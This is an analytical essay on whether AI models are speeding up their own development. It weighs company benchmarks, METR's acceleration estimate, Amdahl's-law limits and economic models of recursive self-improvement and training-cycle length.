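Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

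The result depends on how inefficient the starting code is. METR tested a harder starting point with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Contributors had already made 82 improvements, which together sped up training 33-fold. METR gave six AI models the code behind a recent record and a budget of up to $10,000, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that each further 1 per cent improvement takes about $2,500 worth of human work, so $10,000 would buy about 4 per cent.

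*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent optimising an algorithm to a robot picking apples. The robot quickly collects the low-hanging apples, and then the gains shrink. A leading company's training code has had years of expert attention, so it probably resembles the speedrun more than Anthropic's exercise.

Anthropic has also tested models' judgement, using 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Opus 4.5's idea 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the test is better evidence that newer models have improved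 than that they have better judgement than researchers.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured progress as the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

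None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RL, because Anthropic may have changed the pretraining between models too. Xiaomi's 14-point gain on DeepSWE is a cleaner test because it came within a single RL run, but DeepSWE measures only programming. The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the premise, that RL makes models better at programming, which is a large part of AI research. The models' judgement is also improving, but outsiders cannot separate the reasons.

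### What developers have handed over

The use of models to build their successors is well documented, though almost entirely by the companies themselves. Zero Shot Press' *The Recursive Loop* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was largely writing its own code by January 2026. It presents OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February as official confirmation of the same loop at OpenAI. However, Claude Code is scaffolding, so its improvements to its own code can speed up research without a new RL run.

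OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, its research staff's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) puts the share at 26 per cent. It had been under 1 per cent in February.

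| Self-reported measure | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code written by Claude, May 2026 | Over 80% | Counts code, not progress |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times | Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of productivity |
| Output of Anthropic researchers with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | 4 times | Median guess of 130 employees |
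| Anthropic's research and development led by Claude, August 2026 | 26% | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
| Agent workdays per human workday at OpenAI, August 2026 | 3.1 | Counts running time, not useful work |

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the necessary correction to the last figure, which measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents and not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

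Spending is stronger evidence than running time. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher's daily usage was worth more than $600 at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI also classified what the agents produced. In January, they mainly wrote research and infrastructure code, but by August they were also giving much more technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny share of their output.

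Technical help from AI models can shorten the stoppages in a development cycle. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting after another, found that a debugging option was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days. At OpenAI, researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions.

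### From faster tasks to faster progress

A project does not speed up by the same factor as the tasks that AI helps with. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall effect:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI makes half the work 12 times as fast and the other half stays the same, the project becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI made its half instantaneous, the project would be only twice as fast.

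Human review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic still expects gains to compound, even if Claude never learns good research judgement. It argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that choosing directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. If people still did 5 per cent of it, the work could speed up at most 20-fold. This calculation includes only people's time, but experiments also have to wait for processors.

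OpenAI's data suggest that processors are scarce. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing capacity had also grown considerably, so agents may account for only part of the increase. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra. Over the following week, the processor allocation for RL on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, and RL on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had more experiments waiting than they could run. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than its figures for code and experiments would suggest.

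Staff surveys are a poor way to measure the overall effect. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

Anthropic said in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports on a newer study, which METR conducted with Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. The study estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR had access to training information, results from unreleased models and staff interviews. It attributed about 80 per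 cent of the acceleration to AI use and little to growth in computing capacity. On that estimate, AI use alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The gain came while researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, which supports METR's earlier point about acceleration before full automation. It was also far smaller than some employees perceived. In informal polls in October, some said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Amdahl's law can explain a gap that wide, but so can overoptimistic answers.

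METR's study is the strongest public evidence that AI help speeds up a developer's progress, but readers cannot verify much of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. The company's benchmark index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period used for comparison. METR's estimate covers everything Anthropic does to improve its models, so it does not isolate the effect of one RL run on the next.

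### How strong the feedback has to be

The pace of AI progress could double once without accelerating further. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out what it would take for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

Their model follows algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a developer needs less compute to reach the same capability. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and those models help find better algorithms. Against this, each discovery tends to make the next one harder. The loop sustains itself if:

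return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both been tripling each year, so the return is 1.

The analysis measures capability gain with the Epoch Capabilities Index. More capable models have generally used more training compute, with scores rising about 4.5 points for each doubling (a slope of 6.5 against the natural log of compute). The analysis assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute.

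That leaves the research gain, for which there is almost no direct evidence. It must exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index has to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research more productive by that amount.

Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold increase in output that Anthropic's staff reported to estimate how far away that is. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Spread evenly over those 16 points, a fourfold gain multiplies output by 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 per point, an increase of about 9 per cent. An increase of 15 per cent per point would have required more than a ninefold gain overall.

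The 9 per cent figure is probably too high, because employees tend to overestimate the benefit and their labour is only one input to research. The calculation also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the score of a different model. But an average over more than a year hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger.

The threshold is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list several such estimates, and changing only that number in their formula gives very different thresholds.

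| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 42% |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, frontier models) | 18% |
| 3 times (the paper's choice) | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 7% |

Under the fastest estimate, a 9 per cent gain would be enough for the loop to sustain itself. The conclusion that it does not yet do so is a reasonable best guess, but one uncertain input could reverse it. METR calls the calibration "very loose" in its July note and does not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

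RL makes the calculation even less certain. The slope of 6.5 comes from training compute in general, and the returns to RL compute may be lower. Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help most with problems whose solutions are easy to check, which are also the problems that suit RL. Such help can produce a burst of progress that stops when the remaining problems become the bottleneck. If training has two steps that each use half the compute, cutting one step's compute to almost nothing can at most double efficiency.

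### What a shorter cycle adds

Suppose the first three premises hold and each cycle improves research productivity by a fraction g. If a cycle lasts T days, productivity after a year will have grown by a factor of:

(1 + g)^(365/T)

| Cycle length | Gain per cycle | Growth factor after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 5% | 1.35 |
| 180 days | 5% | 1.10 |
| 180 days | 15% | 1.33 |
| 60 days | 3% | 1.20 |

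A faster cycle helps only if the gain per cycle does not shrink in proportion. A developer that gains 5 per cent every 60 days gains about 15.8 per cent over 180 days, much more than one that gains 5 per cent every 180 days. But a developer that gains 15 per cent every 180 days does almost as well, and one that gains more than 15.8 per cent does better.

The gain could easily shrink by more than that, because some work takes the same time in every cycle. If building and checking environments takes 30 days and each remaining day adds 0.1 percentage points, a 60-day cycle gains 3 per cent and a 180-day cycle gains 15 per cent. Over a year, the longer cycle then compounds to a factor of 1.33, against 1.20 for the shorter one.

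Diminishing returns also limit what shorter cycles can achieve. If the first cycle gains 5 per cent and each later gain is a fifth smaller than the last, the compounded total never exceeds about 28 per cent. Shortening the cycles brings the total close to that limit sooner but doesn't raise the limit.

A constant gain per cycle produces steady exponential growth. For the growth rate to rise, better models have to increase the gain, g, or reduce the cycle length, T. If the first cycle took 60 days and each one after it were 5 per cent shorter than the last, an unlimited number of cycles would fit into 1,200 days. With a fixed gain from each, productivity would become infinite in a finite time, which is how Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion. This could not happen in practice, because the cycle would soon have to be shorter than a single RL step.

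Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the strength of the feedback from its speed. He defines a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = (χ × a) / σ

In this formula, a is how much an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing and integration, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. Small improvements grow from one generation to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

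Cycle length does not appear in the formula, so shortening the cycle cannot by itself turn fading gains into growing ones. Once R is above 1, though, cycle length affects how fast gains grow. When research is otherwise very fast, the effect of an improvement grows by a factor of at most R per cycle. If R is 1.1, the maximum growth per year is a factor of 1.8 with 60-day cycles and 1.2 with 180-day cycles.

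Feedback can still be useful when R is below 1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R never reaches 1, but feedback shortens the time to artificial general intelligence from 24 years to just over 21. He chose the inputs to illustrate the model, so these figures are not forecasts.

### Which time span should T measure?

Changing T can affect the answer more than any plausible change in g. The next table applies the same 5 per cent gain to four time spans.

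| What T measures | Example | Growth factor after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint interval | 5 hours, Cursor's fastest | About 10³⁷ |
| Run duration | 6 days, the upper limit for MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 19 |
| Version interval | 69 days, Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 | 1.29 |
| Delay before an improvement helps the next model | Half a year, Burtsev's assumption | 1.10 |

The first result is absurd because a checkpoint made five hours later does not make research 5 per cent more productive. The run alone is also too short a period to use, because researchers still have to build the next set of tasks and, as Denain and Wu found, final runs use only a minority of research compute.

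The interval between versions looks more reasonable. R&D World dates Fable 5.1 to 1 September, and the Russian-language report *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* dates its successor to 9 November. But work on the successor may have begun long before September, so Fable 5.1 could have helped only with what remained. Staff can also start using a model before its release, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview.

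T should therefore run from the day researchers can use a better model to the day they can use a successor it helped build. This is close to Burtsev's delay. He considers half a year plausible, and uses about 110 days for companies with fast internal development. T can be shorter than a full development cycle if work on the successor has already started, but the new model then has less time to contribute, which reduces g.

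Anthropic's 14-day wait would lengthen this delay directly. If the gain were 5 per cent every half-year, the wait would lower the yearly gain from 10.3 to 9.5 per cent. A 90-day wait, the top of Amodei's proposed range, would lower it to 6.8 per cent.
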